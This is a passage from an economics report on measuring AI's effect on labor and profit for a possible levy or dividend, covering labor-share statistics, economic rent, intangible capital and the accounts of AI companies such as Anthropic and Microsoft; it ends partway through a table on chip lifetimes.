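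Employers could avoid attributing layoffs to AI without lying outright. An employer that reorganizes a department after buying AI can attribute the layoffs to the reorganization. Briefly points to the risk to a company's reputation and to the difficulty of tracing layoffs to technology when companies can take decades to reorganize around it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney whom Giella interviewed, said that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

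The public count may also be too high, because a company that has lost customers may prefer to tell shareholders that AI made the jobs unnecessary. The true number of job cuts caused by AI may therefore lie anywhere between the two accounts, and an auditor could not determine it from either one.

Similar rules took effect in Connecticut in October 2026 and will take effect in California in July 2027. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that California's rule leaves the existing penalties for faulty notices unchanged. New York's legislature has also passed a bill that may require businesses with more than 50 employees to file annual reports on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August, its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York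 State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

The most detailed proposal is the federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which senators from both parties introduced in November 2025. A House version followed in June 2026. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026) lists what employers would report each quarter: people laid off because AI replaced or automated their work, people hired because of AI, people retrained, and vacancies left open for reasons "substantially related" to AI. Employers would have 30 days after each quarter ends to report, according to CIO Dive.

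Counting vacancies would capture the reduced hiring at a law firm that takes on fewer associates without dismissing anyone. But the employer would have to report how many people it would have hired without AI, which only the employer can know, if anyone does. The bill also wouldn't measure profit. If the call center reported every job it cut, the government could estimate the $8 million it saved in wages but not the $3 million it kept as profit.

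### How Microsoft reports AI revenue

Microsoft's reports on its AI revenue have been hard to use, although reports from companies that sell AI should be more reliable because these companies have invoices to count. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that its AI business had passed a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $13 billion, according to Fortune's *Microsoft's AI business has topped an annual revenue run rate* (2025). Microsoft hadn't published a detailed breakdown, so the investment firm BOND could say only that the figure "likely" included AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, along with several of its Copilot assistants and other products. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later put the run rate at $37 billion, according to The American Bazaar.

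In September 2026 Microsoft changed how it divides its business in its accounts. It would now report Azure's revenue in dollars every quarter, but it also narrowed what counts as Azure. *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure* (Constantin, 2026) lists what Microsoft removed, including cloud services from GitHub, Microsoft's platform for programmers, and Security Copilot, an AI assistant.

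*Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) reports Azure's revenue for the quarter to the end of September 2026. That figure is not a good measure of AI revenue, because it includes ordinary data storage and web hosting but leaves out the AI assistants that Microsoft sells with its office software. Azure is part of a larger unit called "Agents and Infra", but that unit also includes Microsoft 365 and LinkedIn, according to *Microsoft FY27 Reporting Shakeup Raises Transparency Questions* (Anderson, 2026). The unit brought in $76.8 billion that quarter, or 83% of the company's revenue, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, whose business highlights have no separate line for AI.

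Microsoft could have had legitimate reasons for changing its reporting. Nellis (2026), in *Microsoft to reveal Azure cloud sales in financial reporting shift*, points out that the new figure allows a direct comparison with Amazon and Google. US accounting rules also let companies divide their results according to how managers run the business, which can change. The Chinese news service 财联社 (2026) reports in *微软十余年来首次大改财报结构* that Nadella attributed the change to AI blurring the boundaries between products, a reason that would trouble any tax authority. Still, if a levy had applied to Azure revenue, moving Security Copilot elsewhere would have reduced the tax base without any change in what Microsoft sold.

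Calculating AI profit from AI revenue would also require splitting shared costs. If a Microsoft data center costs $1 billion a year and serves both AI and ordinary cloud customers, the company could split that cost according to electricity use, computing time or revenue, and each method would give a different AI profit.

Microsoft reports how one AI item, its investment in OpenAI, affects its profit. The investment lowered net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025 and raised it by $207 million a year later, so net income grew by 32% with the investment included and by 18% without it. Neither growth figure shows what Microsoft earned by selling AI or by using it.

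### Telling investors one thing and the tax authority another

Companies have good reasons to exaggerate their use of AI to investors, and some have faced penalties for it. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were completing them by hand.

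Those cases concerned claims about whether the AI existed or did the work at all. Exaggerated savings from a working system would be much harder to prove. If a company claimed $80 million of savings when the real figure was $50 million, it could defend many different assumptions about what it would have spent without the AI. A company that wanted to report only $20 million to a tax authority could do the same.

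There is no levy on AI-attributable profit to observe, so the claim that companies would understate that profit is a prediction, though a fairly safe one. No employer in New York ticked the box, even though they would have owed nothing extra for doing so.

A government could try to set the two incentives against each other by taxing companies on the AI savings they announce to investors. The idea has some merit, because many chief executives would still make the announcement and pay the tax. Suppose a company announces lasting savings of $100 million a year and investors pay $15 for each dollar of annual profit. If investors believe the announcement, the $75 million a year left after a 25% levy would add $1.125 billion to the company's market value.

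But the rule would apply only to companies that make such announcements, and many private companies don't. A listed company could avoid the rule by calling the $100 million "efficiency savings" and not mentioning AI, because investors care about the amount and not much about its cause.

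## What the labor share can and cannot show

The labor share is the fraction of value added or income paid to workers, including benefits. US government statisticians publish it every quarter, and anyone can calculate it without asking companies about their AI. At the call center, AI cut wages from $58 million to $50 million and value added from $75 million to $70 million, so the labor share fell from 77.3% to 71.4%. If thousands of companies did the same, and the workers didn't find equally well-paid jobs elsewhere, the national share would fall too.

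The national figure covers companies that sell AI, their suppliers and their customers, so it doesn't matter which of them ends up with the profit. It is also hard to manipulate through internal prices, because moving profit between two subsidiaries in the same country leaves the national total unchanged. (Profit booked abroad does drop out.)

The labor share is an attractive gauge of who gains from AI. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* calls it "a barometer of who has the upper hand" between labor and capital. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) quotes Representative Ro Khanna, who called the decline "the central economic issue of our time" and wants workers to share in AI's productivity gains. A law could also use it as a trigger, for example by starting a public dividend once the labor share falls below 50%.

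### The latest figures

The best-known US series comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* gives the formula:

labor share = labor compensation in the sector / output of the sector in current dollars

The nonfarm business sector makes up about three quarters of the economy. Its labor share was 63.9% at the start of 2000 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. It then fell to 52.8% in the second quarter. The newest release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), puts it at 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

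A second measure divides employee compensation by gross domestic income (GDI), the total income from production in the country. This share was 49.6% in the third quarter, and International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that it is on track to be below half for 2026 as a whole. That would be the second such year since records began in 1929, not the first, as the article says. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* gives 49.5% for 1929 and a peak of 58.4% in 1970.

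The labor share can fall without pay falling. The average hourly wage equals the labor share times output per hour. If an hour of work produces $100 and workers receive 60% of it, they earn $60. If automation then raises output to $125 an hour and their share falls to 52%, they earn $65.

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling labor share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their model assumes competitive markets, and they accept that wages would fall if companies used market power to lower the share. Still, if a fall in the labor share triggered a dividend meant to replace lost pay, the dividend could easily start in a year when pay rose.

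### How 47% becomes 22.6%

DiSalvo and York argue in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* that if labor receives 53% of output, the owners of capital receive much less than the other 47%, because a large part of that 47% is not anyone's income.

The table starts from gross domestic income (GDI), which was $32.2 trillion at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2026. Employees received 50.4 cents of each dollar, leaving 49.6 cents. This is more than the 47 cents in the BLS measure, partly because the GDI measure counts none of self-employed people's income as pay, while BLS counts some of it. The table then removes the disputed items one at a time. The second and third rows are approximate because they come from rounded figures.

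| Change to the measure | Counted as capital's (cents) | Total divided (cents) | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything except employee compensation | 49.6 | 100 | 49.6% |
| Leave out depreciation | 33.2 | 83.6 | 39.7% |
| Leave out production taxes, including tariffs | 26.2 | 76.6 | 34.2% |
| Leave out corporate income tax | 23.4 | 73.8 | 31.7% |
| Count proprietors' income as labor's | 16.7 | 73.8 | 22.6% |

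Depreciation makes the largest difference. It is the cost of replacing buildings, equipment and software as they wear out, so it isn't income for the owners. Subtracting it from value added matters more with AI because computer chips lose their value within a few years. Suppose a company with value added of $100 million a year pays $60 million in wages and has $10 million of depreciation, which leaves $30 million for its owners. It then replaces $10 million of labor with computers that lose $10 million of value a year. Its gross labor share falls from 60% to 50%, although its owners still get $30 million. After depreciation is subtracted from value added, the labor share falls only from 66.7% to 62.5%.

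Production taxes, which include sales taxes, property taxes and tariffs, go to the government but count toward the non-labor part of GDI. If tariffs brought in another $100 billion and raised total income by the same amount, the employees' share would fall from 50.4% to about 50.2% without any change in their pay or in profits.

The last row concerns the income of proprietorships and partnerships, which mixes pay for the owners' work with a return on their investment. Counting all of it as capital income gives 31.7%, and counting it all as labor income gives 22.6%. DiSalvo and York cite recent research suggesting that most of it is labor income, so they think even 31.7% is too high.

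Removing corporate income tax is harder to defend, because it measures profits after tax but wages before income tax. With corporate tax included, capital's share is between 25.5% and 34.2%. A levy on profit would normally apply to profit before tax, so these figures are probably more useful for designing one.

### Has capital gained or not?

DiSalvo and York work for Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favors lower taxes on investment, and they wrote their article to rebut claims that capital is taking half of all income. They are mostly right about the size of capital's share. They point out that labor's share of net income (income after depreciation and certain taxes) rose from about 69% in the late 1940s to about 75% in the 1970s and has since fallen to 68.3%.

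But the same accounts show that, excluding proprietors' income, capital's share of net income rose from 17% in 2000 to 22.6% in 2026. The difference is worth about $1.3 trillion a year at today's income. The largest jump came in 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have caused that jump.

Long, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that promotes innovation, raises a different objection, that the falling labor share doesn't show a growing share of the gains flowing to shareholders. After-tax corporate profits grew by 113% between the first quarters of 2015 and 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68%. But dividends and interest grew by only 52%, because companies kept most of the extra profit to reinvest. Long's argument is weak on who owns the gains, because retained profit still belongs to the shareholders and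 tends to raise the value of their shares.

Jared Bernstein, a former chair of President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, takes the opposite position. Writing as econjared in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, he accepts that the labor share has measurement problems but thinks its decline is real. As evidence, he notes that the share has fallen despite low unemployment, which normally helps workers demand more pay. He also cites the journalist Greg Ip's finding that hourly wages had risen 3% since the end of 2019 after inflation, while profits had risen 50%.

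A measure that doesn't use the labor share gives some support to Bernstein's view. Axios quotes Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who found that the rate of return on capital at nonfinancial corporations was still high by historical standards in early 2026, after a jump around the pandemic. The evidence that capital has gained since 2000 is therefore fairly good. How much of the gain came from AI is less clear, because economists have also blamed globalization, weaker competition, weaker unions and an aging population for the fall in the labor share.

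### The New York Fed's tests

*The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, June 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares the labor share's fall since the pandemic with earlier recessions and recoveries to see whether it is unusual. The share rose sharply when COVID arrived, then declined and flattened out 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. This was closer to the pattern of the 1980s and 1990s than to the recoveries after 2000, when the share fell more steeply and never really came back.

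They then asked whether the economy had shifted toward industries that need fewer workers. A shift-share calculation answers this by splitting a change into two parts, one within industries and one between them. A common version is

ΔS = Σ w̄ᵢ Δsᵢ + Σ s̄ᵢ Δwᵢ

S is the national labor share, sᵢ is the share of industry *i*'s output that it pays to workers, and wᵢ is the industry's share of national output. Δ means the change over the period, and a bar means the average of the first and last years. The first sum is the part of ΔS that comes from changes within industries, and the second is the part that comes from shifts in output between them.

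Suppose hospitals pay 70% of their output to workers, factories pay 40%, and each produces half of national output. The national labor share is 55%. If factories grow to 60% of output, the national share falls to 52%, even though the share within each industry hasn't changed. It also falls to 52% if both industries stay the same size but each pays workers three percentage points less of its output.

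The New York Fed economists applied the method to payrolls, excluding benefits, for 1999–2004, 2007–2012 and 2019–2024. In all three periods, the decline in the labor share came from within industries, and shifts between industries contributed little or nothing. They concluded that the recent decline resembles earlier ones and that there is little evidence it will develop differently.

This doesn't rule out an effect from AI. The call center, the insurer and the law firm would all reduce their labor share within their own industries, so widespread automation should produce a within-industry fall. If customers leave a company with a large staff for a rival in the same industry that runs mostly on AI, that change also counts as "within". Higher prices from weaker competition would produce a within-industry fall too, so the method can't separate the causes, even though it can show where the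 labor share fell.

AI was also still small in the years the calculation covers. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, estimate its weight in US production at about 2.4%. The national accounts don't list AI capital separately, so they estimated the amount of AI hardware themselves from data on chips and their prices. The hardware grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, in 2019 dollars and adjusted for quality, but was still worth less than 5% as much as the country's buildings and other structures.

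Employee compensation barely changed as a share of GDI in the first two years after ChatGPT's release, going from 51.7% in 2022 to 51.9% in 2024. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 49.6%. AI use grew quickly during that time, but the United States also raised tariffs in 2025, which automatically lowers this measure. The 2.3-point fall doesn't show how much of it to attribute to AI or to tariffs.

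### Pay that turns into profit

Taxpayers already affect the labor share, even though no levy depends on it. Small business owners often supply both work and capital, so statisticians have to decide how much of their income to count as pay.

BLS assumes that an hour of a self-employed person's labor is worth the average hourly compensation of employees in the sector, and counts the rest of the person's income as capital income. Suppose that average is $50 an hour, and a self-employed consultant earns $250,000 for 2,000 hours of work. BLS would count $100,000 as labor income and $150,000 as capital income, even if the consultant's only business asset is a laptop.

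DiSalvo and York estimate that this method assigned less than a fifth of proprietors' income to capital in 1990 and assigns about half today. The economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin had documented a similar trend up to 2012. At today's level of proprietors' income, raising capital's share from a fifth to a half shifts about $650 billion a year from labor to capital, or roughly 2.7% of nonfarm business output. Some of that money is probably pay for skilled work.

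Economists can avoid the problem by looking only at corporations, which report wages and profits separately. But the owners of many corporations also work in them and can choose whether to call their income wages or profit. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick found that changes in US tax law led many owners to switch to business forms whose profits are taxed on the owners' personal returns. These owners can often save tax by taking less salary and more profit.

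Suppose a surgeon owns a clinic with value added of $1 million. The clinic pays the surgeon a salary of $600,000 and the other staff $300,000, which leaves a profit of $100,000, so its labor share is 90%. If the surgeon cuts the salary to $250,000 and takes the other $350,000 as profit, the labor share drops to 55%. The clinic treats the same patients with the same staff, and the surgeon receives the same income before tax.

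According to Bernstein's summary, Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the labor share's decline to this kind of relabeling. Much of the missing labor income is in professional services, finance and health care. Bernstein adds that the relabeled income goes mainly to people at the top, so it still matters for inequality. But counting it as a gain from automation would be a mistake, including in professional services and finance, where people expect AI to replace a lot of work.

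### Using it as a national trigger

One percentage point of GDI is $322 billion a year. That is about $950 for every US resident, or four fifths of what the Congressional Budget Office expects corporate taxes to raise in 2026. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), profits rose by $206 billion at an annual rate in the third quarter. That is about two thirds of a percentage point of GDI.

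Changing the definition of capital's income changes the total by much more than one percentage point of the labor share does. Capital's income is $16 trillion if it includes everything except employee compensation, while DiSalvo and York's estimates range from $5.4 trillion to $7.5 trillion. The treatment of proprietors' income alone accounts for the $2.1 trillion difference between their lowest and highest estimates, which is more than six times the value of one point. The choice of definition in a law could therefore change the measured gain to capital more than AI is likely to change it in several years.

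These errors matter less for a trigger than for a tax base, because a trigger depends on changes in the labor share over time. If the law fixed one definition, an error that stayed the same every year would do little harm. But some of the errors described above change from year to year. The capital part of proprietors' income in the BLS series has grown for decades, and tariffs change with each administration.

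Revisions also matter when the share is close to the threshold. In its latest release, BLS lowered its estimate of second-quarter growth in hourly pay by one percentage point at an annual rate. A revision of that size lowers the labor share by about 0.13 percentage points, or around $30 billion a year.

A trigger based on a low labor share would also work badly in recessions. Profits usually fall faster than wages in a downturn, so the labor share rises. Employee compensation rose from 53.3% of gross domestic income in 2019 to 54.6% in 2020, when millions of people lost their jobs. A dividend that depended on a low labor share could have stopped that year.

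A better trigger would use net income averaged over several years, exclude tariffs, and apply a fixed rule to proprietors' income. The government could reasonably use it to decide when a national dividend starts or grows, if the aim is to share capital's gains whatever their cause. It would be much less suitable for a dividend meant to pay out only AI's gains. In either case, the government would need another measure to decide which companies pay.

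### Using it in a company's bill

Suppose a law taxed each company on the fall in its own labor share. The call center would have paid $54.1 million in wages at its old labor share of 77.3%, but it paid $50 million. The law would tax the $4.1 million difference, which matches neither the $8 million the company saved on wages nor the $3 million it gained in profit.

The company could also easily reduce this amount. If its owners work in the business and take $2 million as salaries instead of dividends, wages rise to $52 million and the taxable amount falls by almost half, to $2.1 million. This is the reverse of the clinic's relabeling, and accountants could presumably arrange it too.

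Outsourcing distorts the taxable amount even when nobody is trying to avoid the levy. If the call center hands $10 million of cleaning and office work to a contractor at the same cost, its wages fall to $40 million and its value added to $60 million. The labor share drops to 66.7% and the taxable amount rises from $4.1 million to $6.4 million, although the company has automated nothing more. In the national figures, the contractor's wages would make up for the wages the call center no longer pays.

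The companies at the center of the debate might owe nothing. An AI lab that loses money can pay its staff more than its value added, which gives it a labor share above 100%. A new company that has used AI from its first day has no earlier labor share to compare with.

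## Separating economic rent from the return on intangible capital

The labor share can fall even if companies earn no economic rent, because the income that doesn't go to workers also has to replace worn-out equipment and give investors a normal return. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models an economy without rent, because competition pushes prices down to cost. In the model, if machines take over another 5% of the tasks in private business, the sector's labor share falls by five percentage points. All of that income pays for the machines, so a tax on rent would collect nothing from this automation.

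### The cost of capital a company already owns

Economists find rent by subtracting the other costs from value added:

value added = labor compensation + user cost × capital stock + economic rent

(In practice they also subtract production taxes.) Payroll records show labor compensation. The user cost is harder, as Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, explains. If companies leased all their equipment, one could add up the leasing bills, but most companies own theirs and never receive a bill for using it. So economists estimate what the yearly bill would be for each dollar of equipment:

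u = r + δ − π

Here *r* is the required return, an average of the returns lenders and shareholders need. Depreciation, δ, is the share of its value that an asset loses in a year from aging, and π is the expected change in the price of a new asset of the same kind. Computing equipment tends to get cheaper, so its π is negative, which raises its user cost.

Suppose a company rents out computing power from servers worth $1 billion. Its value added is $500 million and it pays its staff $120 million. Each year, the servers lose 20% of their value through age, and the price of new ones falls by 5%.

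| Required return | User cost | Cost of capital ($ million) | Economic rent ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 350 | 30 |
| 12% | 37% | 370 | 10 |
| 14% | 39% | 390 | −10 |

The return that shareholders require is an estimate. Raising it from 10% to 12% removes two thirds of the measured rent without any change in the company. Barkai sets it five percentage points above the yield on ten-year US government bonds, but other reasonable assumptions differ from his by two points or more.

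Risk makes rent harder to measure at AI companies. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI labs and need an average return of 10% after a year. If nine labs fail and become worthless, the tenth must be worth $11 billion to provide that return. Someone who looks only at the successful lab would call $9.9 billion of its $10 billion gain rent, although the investors as a group earned none.

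Taxes also affect the user cost, so Barkai multiplies it by (1 − *z*τ)/(1 − τ), where τ is the corporate tax rate and *z* is the present value of the tax deductions for one dollar of equipment. At a 21% tax rate, if the deductions are spread over several years and are worth only 85 cents today, the user cost rises by about 4%. If the company can deduct the whole dollar immediately, *z* is 1 and the tax has no effect on the user cost.

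### The dispute over factorless income

Barkai applied the method to US corporations outside finance from 1984 to 2014. Interest rates fell a lot, which lowered the required rate of return on capital (his term for the whole user cost) from 18.9% to 13.3%. Companies didn't buy enough extra capital to offset this, so capital costs fell from 32% of value added to 25%. The labor share also fell, so pure profit, the remainder, rose from −5.6% of value added to 7.9%. That increase was worth $1.2 trillion in 2014, or about $14,600 per employee.

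Barkai attributes the fall in the labor share to weaker competition. The labor share fell more in industries where a few companies had gained a larger part of sales, and this result doesn't depend on any estimate of capital.

An earlier draft had put pure profit much higher. AcaWiki's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* lists the figures from 2016:

| | Capital costs, 2014 | Pure profit, 1984 | Pure profit, 2014 |
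|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 draft | 16.9% | 2.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 article | 25% | −5.6% | 7.9% |

Pure profit rises by 13.5 percentage points in both the draft and the article, but its 2014 level is twice as high in the draft. The draft based the cost of capital on bond yields, while the article also counts the higher return that shareholders require. A constant error in the level doesn't affect the measured growth in rents, but it does change the amount to which a levy on rent would apply. On the article's figures, adding two percentage points to the required return in 2014 would cut pure profit from 7.9% of value added to about 4.1%, or by roughly $330 billion.

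Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman doubt that the remainder is profit at all. In *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2018), they call it "factorless income" because the accounts can't assign it to labor or measured capital, and they test three explanations for it using US data going back to 1960.

If all the income left after labor and estimated capital costs is profit, then profits rose almost whenever real interest rates fell, and fell when rates rose. "Accounting for Factorless Income" treats this close link as suspicious, because an error in the estimated cost of capital would also produce it. Profits would also have been higher in the 1960s and 1970s than they are now, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition has weakened since 1980. Barkai's data start in 1984, near the low point for profits. Matthew Rognlie found a similar pattern using capital's share of net income.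 Outside housing, that share fell until the 1970s and then recovered, so its overall rise since 1948 came from housing.

Unmeasured capital could plausibly explain the factorless income of recent decades. But to explain the 1960s as well, it would have had to make up more than half of the capital stock at a time when most companies did not own a computer. Barkai separately tested this explanation using many scenarios of missing intangible capital. None accounted for the whole rise in profit. Those that came close needed missing capital in 2014 to be much larger than the $14.6 trillion of structures, equipment and intellectual property that the government had counted.

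Karabarbounis and Neiman favor the explanation that the return companies need has not fallen along with bond yields. This explanation gives the steadiest results over time, although they admit they can't say why that return and bond yields should differ. In the same year, Emmanuel Farhi and François Gourio offered part of an answer, attributing the growing gap between the return on capital and safe interest rates to higher risk premiums, more market power and more unmeasured intangibles.

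The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds has since risen, from an average of about 2.5% in 2014 to a little over 4% in 2025. Unless expected inflation rose as much, rent measured by Barkai's method would be considerably lower in 2025 than in 2014, even if companies had the same sales, staff and equipment. The amount a company owes on its economic rent would then depend on the bond market, which seems hard to defend to the people who receive the dividend.

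### Counting software, research and data as capital

The capital stock in the identity also depends on what statisticians count as capital. Suppose a company has value added of $100 million and pays its staff $70 million, including $20 million for programmers who write software that the company will use for years. If statisticians treat the programmers' pay as a running cost, the labor share is 70%. If they treat the software as an investment, the company has also produced a $20 million asset for its own use, so value added rises to $120 million and the labor share falls to 58.3%.

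The US made this change in its accounts for software first, then for research spending in 2013. *Is the US labour share as constant as we thought?*, by Bunker, summarizes an early version of a study of the consequences by Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng. Intellectual property grew from 8% of US investment in 1947 to 26% in 2013. When it is included, the labor share starts to fall in 1947 instead of decades later, and falls twice as far. Intellectual property accounts for the entire decline. The version published in *Econometrica* in 2020, which covers about 90 years, reaches the same conclusion.

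This result depends on the accounting choice to assign the whole extra $20 million to the owners of capital. If the programmers accept lower wages in exchange for shares, some of the return on the software is really theirs.

Counting an intangible asset as capital reduces measured rent only if the stock of that asset grows more slowly than the required rate of return, r. Counting it adds the year's new investment to value added and the user cost of the existing stock to costs. If the stock is worth K, grows at rate g, depreciates at rate δ and has a steady price, new investment is (g + δ)K and the user cost is (r + δ)K. Measured rent therefore changes by (g − r)K.

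When software spending is treated as investment rather than an expense, measured rent changes by the growth in the software stock minus the required return on it. For a company with $40 million of software and a required return of 10%, growth of 5% a year adds $2 million and the required return subtracts $4 million, so rent falls by $2 million. If the stock doubles in a year, rent rises by $36 million. Some of a mature company's apparent rent is therefore a return on intangible capital. A fast-growing AI lab may be earning more than its accounts show.

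*The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) describes the same effect over time. An insurer that adopts AI may have its claims staff spend months testing the system and rewriting procedures. They process fewer claims during those months, and statisticians don't count the new procedures as output, so productivity looks lower than it is. Later the staff process more claims, but the work that made this possible was never recorded as investment, so productivity growth looks higher than it is. The insurer's profit also looks too low at first and too high later, so an official who measured its rent in the later years would count the return on those months of work as rent.

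"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that counting the intangible investments that accompanied computers and software would have made US productivity 15.9% higher than the official level at the end of 2017. It infers the size of these investments from stock market values, because an extra dollar of computer equipment is associated with much more than a dollar of extra company value. This method suits the paper's purpose but would be a poor way to separate intangible capital from rent. Share prices also include expected monopoly profits, so the method may count some rent as capital.

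International rules are moving toward counting more intangible assets. In March 2025, the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted the 2025 System of National Accounts, the manual countries follow to calculate GDP. It treats data that a company uses in production for more than a year as a produced asset, and AI systems as a type of software that statisticians should identify separately. Most countries plan to implement it around 2029 or 2030.

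The manual values data that a company creates for itself at what they cost to produce. Suppose the insurer spent $10 million organizing its claims records, and the records now add $40 million a year to its income. With a user cost of 30% of the $10 million, the records account for $3 million of that income, and the other $37 million still appears as rent. Some people would call this correct, since the insurer's customers supplied the underlying facts for free. But a company that thinks its data are worth more than they cost will still disagree with the result under the new rules.

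### What the accounts of AI companies show

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, in October, and an amendment with third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports a net loss of $42 billion for that year, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge.

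The table shows how far measures of profit diverged in the first nine months of 2026, when revenue was $33.2 billion. It uses figures from *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), except for cash flow, which comes from the research company Sacra. The last column shows what a 25% levy would collect if it gave no refunds for losses.

| Measure | Amount ($ billion) | 25% levy ($ billion) |
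|---|---|---|
| Net result | −104.0 | 0 |
| Operating result | −1.3 | 0 |
| Operating result plus interest earned | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Operating cash flow | 6.6 | 1.7 |

Anthropic's first-half net loss is nearly useless for measuring rent. Most of it is a charge for convertible notes, which affects how investors divide the company among themselves and isn't a cost of producing anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismisses the loss on these grounds and calls the company profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. He is right about the notes, but cash flow leaves out what the company pays its staff in shares, which costs the other shareholders money.

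Operating profit is also unstable from quarter to quarter. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.7 billion in the first quarter and an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as attributing the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice and $2 billion for matching donations. Rijo notes that the 2026 figures are unaudited.

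OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts, but its audited statement for 2025 reached the press. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The net loss was $60.4 billion. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft for computing and other services.

#### Training costs

US accounting rules generally treat research and development as a cost of the year in which a company pays for it, even if the result earns money later. In a 2025 interview with John Collison of Stripe, Dario Amodei used a simple example to explain why this treatment makes a growing AI lab look unprofitable. Each model in the example costs ten times as much to train as the one before and earns twice its training cost the following year.

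| Year | Revenue from last year's model ($ million) | Cost of training the next one ($ million) | Profit if the lab deducts training at once ($ million) | Profit if it deducts training when the model earns ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 1,000 | −800 | 100 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 10,000 | −8,000 | 1,000 |

The lab's yearly loss grows from $100 million to $8 billion even though every model makes money. The last column is closer to what most people mean by profit, but it counts the $10 billion model as an asset before anyone knows whether customers will want it. The lab also can't easily stop training and keep the $1 billion, because its customers would move to a competitor's newer model. Part of what the lab spends on the next model is therefore the cost of keeping its existing customers.

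The 2025 US tax law uses the first method, allowing companies to deduct domestic research costs immediately, though they must spread the cost of research done abroad over 15 years. A lab like the one in the example would owe no tax on its profit until its training costs stopped growing so quickly.

#### Leases and payment in shares

Anthropic used to buy most of its computing power as a service from cloud companies and recorded the cost as the capacity became available. Strauss and O'Reilly report that it is increasingly leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and that accounting rules treat these leases more like equipment purchases. The Broadcom leases average $32 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

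If accounting rules treat a lease as a purchase on credit, part of each payment counts as interest, which companies subtract only after calculating operating profit. Anthropic's operating profit could improve even if it paid the same amount for the same chips. A company that leases chips this way would owe more under a levy on operating profit than one that buys an identical service from a cloud provider.

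Bayraktar's formula is based on capital spending, so it would probably overlook rented AI. For example, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started.

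Payment in shares creates a similar disagreement about costs. According to Nolan, Anthropic's operating margin in the second quarter was 8% with share-based pay and charitable charges included, and 19% without them. The difference was about $1.2 billion. Even if shares count as pay, the amount depends on when they are valued. Suppose a company grants an engineer options worth $200,000, and the engineer gains $2 million by exercising them four years later. The company's accounts show a cost of $200,000. For the most common type of option, its tax return shows a deduction of $2 million, and Barkai notes that the national accounts also count the gain as employee compensation in the year the options are exercised.

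A company whose share price has risen tenfold can legally report much less profit to the tax authority than to its investors. Arguably the engineer's extra $1.8 million is a share of the company's rent, but the identity counts it as labor compensation.

### How long an AI chip lasts

Cloud companies report steadier profits than AI labs, but those reported profits depend on how long the companies expect their chips to last. In January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years.

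A hypothetical data center cost $10 billion, with $6 billion spent on chips and $4 billion on buildings, power and cooling that should last 20 years. Its customers pay $3 billion a year.

| | Chips last three years | Chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.0 | 3.0 |
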